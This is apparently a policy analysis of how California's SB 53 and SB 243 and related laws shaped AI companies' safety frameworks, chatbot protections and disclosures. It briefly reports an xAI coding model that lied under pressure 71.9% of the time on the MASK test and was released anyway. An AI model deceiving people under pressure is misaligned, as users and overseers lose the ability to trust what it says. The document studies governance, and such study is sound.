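A count gives every commitment equal weight, though some matter more than others. Meta strengthened more commitments than it weakened, but it weakened its rule for models it rates as high risk from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". Anthropic's revision dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

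Anthropic wrote in December that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later it publicly gave up its best-known commitment, explaining the decision at length and citing competition. The law did not apply because the commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also said that it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. If he is right, a weaker promise might produce more honest testing, and the count of weakened commitments would overstate the loss.

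SB 53 requires companies to justify important revisions, but not to list the changes. Zhu found that companies' accounts did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before 1 January 2026, and 67% in the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made disclosure worse, but there is no sign that it helped. Zhu is the only person who coded the changes. When AI models repeated the coding, their totals were similar, but they often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part.

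Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now does so at least every twelve months, a change it attributed to aligning with "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European code both call for yearly reviews, so the legal minimum seems to have led Microsoft to lower its own standard to match.

xAI's revision is more troubling. In August 2025, when its framework was voluntary, it set a limit on a test called MASK, which measures how often a model lies under pressure. A model that lied more than half the time could not go out. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to coding models. xAI (2025) kept the limit in its SB 53 framework that December, along with a rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The state could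 now enforce both numbers. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) replaced them with a general promise that risks would be "acceptable".

The new version borrows heavily from the European code, so xAI may simply have swapped one template for another. But two months after the revision, which weakened 24 commitments, Zhu found no published account of the changes. If there was none, xAI appears to have missed the 30-day deadline for a justification. The attorney general could easily check for this violation, since it would depend on whether a page exists.

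All of this evidence concerns what companies publish, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may tighten its internal procedures while simplifying its public text, or do the reverse. There is less evidence of how companies behave, but one example comes from Google. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the standard model. When asked for new risk evaluations, Google pointed to those of the older model and said it had also run further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, and Gallagher concluded that the public had been using a new model for seven days. SB 53 requires a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model, so if Gallagher is right, the public did not get that report on time.

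### Chatbots: lawsuits came first

Chatbot products changed visibly for teenagers, and the dates of the changes and the lawsuits make it easier to work out why. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. That week the company announced a clearer notice in every chat that the character is not a real person, and an alert after an hour of use. California's SB 243 required very similar features from January 2026.

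| Change | When | What had just happened | Required by SB 243? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI adds notices and time alerts | October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | Yes, in similar form, 14 months later |
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself, sued in August | No |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | More lawsuits, a federal inquiry, and the signing of SB 243 | No |

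The two larger changes went beyond what SB 243 requires, and OpenAI made its change before Newsom signed the bill. Lawsuits and bad publicity explain both changes better than the statute does. The third row is less clear-cut. Character.AI cited press reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban, sixteen days after Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter AB 1064. The company might well have expected the stricter bill to return. The threat of a law can also change conduct, though no one would credit that change to a statute.

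SB 243's own effect is more likely to show up among small companion apps that nobody has sued. Families' lawyers pursue companies with money and a famous name, but the law applies to every operator with users in California. The law also prevents the big companies from removing the safety features once the publicity fades. Starting in July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will give the first numbers that don't depend on a lawsuit.

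The effects of lawsuits and statutes will be harder to separate because Oregon's 2026 chatbot law, as Engine notes, lets individuals sue. A family could base its case on a missing warning without having to prove that the product was defective. Engine objects that this invites bad-faith claims, but it also lets individuals enforce the law without depending on an attorney general's budget.

### What disclosure did for identity theft

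Older disclosure laws show that a duty to report can change conduct even without a safety standard. In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, and most other states followed over the next few years. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states that had a law and states that did not yet have one, allowing for fixed differences between states and for national trends. The laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

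As a made-up example, suppose two states each start with 100 theft reports per 100,000 people. The state that passes a law rises to 108, and the one that doesn't rises to 115. Judging by the other state, the law left theft about 6% lower than it would have been. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the law had failed, because theft went up. The 6% estimate could be too small, because people who receive a notice check their accounts and report thefts they would have missed.

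SB 53 may not work as well as breach notice laws. A breach notice goes to the person at risk, who can cancel a card or freeze a credit file, while an incident report goes to a state office in confidence and the people at risk never hear of it. Breach notices also name the company, and the embarrassment gives it a reason to improve its security. California's yearly summaries of incident reports will leave the names out. A breach is also easier to identify, because someone either took the data or didn't, whereas a developer has to judge for itself whether a model's deception raised the risk of catastrophe.

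The breach study's design won't work for frontier safety laws either. Romanosky and colleagues could compare dozens of states whose laws started on different dates, and the harm was common enough to count. Only three states have frontier safety laws, the same few companies are subject to all of them, and there have been no catastrophes, so a successful law wouldn't change the count. Chatbot laws suit the design better because more states have passed them, on different dates, and the harms are more frequent.

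### Symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law (not Murray Edelman, who wrote about the reassured public), gave a more pessimistic account of what companies do with vague rules. Her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* examined how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do and was weakly enforced. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which showed that they took the law seriously but left managers largely free to hire and promote as before. In later work she argued that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, so companies had in effect helped define what obeying the law meant.

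SB 53 has the features she described, since companies write their own standards and the state has few ways to check them. Zhu's results also fit her account. When companies described changes to their commitments, they failed to clearly identify 70% of those that weakened the commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. Zhu explains this through related research on organizations that present one thing and do another. A less cynical possible explanation is that the writers are proud of the new parts and describe those. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

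Some compliance structures do change outcomes. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to bring women and minorities into management, while employers that made particular people responsible for results had the broadest gains. This suggests that the length of an AI company's framework matters less than whether it names someone who can stop a release.

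By that standard, most frameworks do poorly. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks a median score of 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the agreement of top executives, and it urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding their own safety advisers. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they govern these decisions but not to give anyone a veto.

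### What a weak law can still do

The whistleblower rules may be SB 53's most useful part, because they don't depend on the state discovering problems itself. A covered employee who suffers retaliation after reporting a danger can sue, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that the burden of proof can shift to the developer. An employee who was fired has to prove that the report contributed to the firing, but not what the managers were thinking. The company then has to show that it would have fired the person anyway. Successful plaintiffs can also recover their legal fees, which matters when the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

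The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. Employees who see this may stay silent whatever protections the law gives them.

A published framework can also be useful in court. The law firm ZwillGen warned developers that misleading statements in their safety documents may now expose them to civil liability. Precise promises help plaintiffs most. A lawyer could have shown a jury that an xAI model answered more than 1 in 20 restricted questions, but would find it much harder to prove that a risk was not "acceptable". A framework can also help the defense. If courts treat AI frameworks the way Lauren Edelman thought they treated equal opportunity offices, a developer could cite its framework as proof of reasonable care.

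SB 53 also gives officials a reason to learn the subject. Someone in the Office of Emergency Services has to read the reports and decide which ones matter. A state with a few such people, including one who worked with Ziosi and colleagues, is better able to write a stronger law and notice evasive company reports than a state that starts hiring after a disaster.

### False reassurance

Despite these benefits, people may believe the law protects them more than it does. xAI could truthfully say that it had published a framework under California's safety law, SB 53, in the same year that the Future of Life Institute gave it an overall grade of F. A business customer that asks only whether a supplier complies with SB 53 would learn very little about the supplier's models.

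The law does not appear to have lulled ordinary voters. Nine months after it took effect, most Americans still thought AI was developing too fast, and state politicians were competing to propose more rules. Murray Edelman's prediction of a quiet public has failed so far, though that may be due more to the hacking of Hugging Face than to anything in the law.

Officials and other professionals who rely on paperwork are probably at greater risk of false reassurance. Members of Congress could adopt SB 53 as a national standard, believing it had worked in California. The audits due to begin in Illinois in 2028 could make this worse because an auditor's approval is more convincing than a company's own word. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework is easy to satisfy. Zhu adds that an auditor who reads only the current text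 will treat every unannounced weakening as the new baseline.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each changed commitment and state whether it became stronger or weaker. This would add little work, since Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its voluntary policy. Anthropic did not publish one for the revision that dropped the pause.
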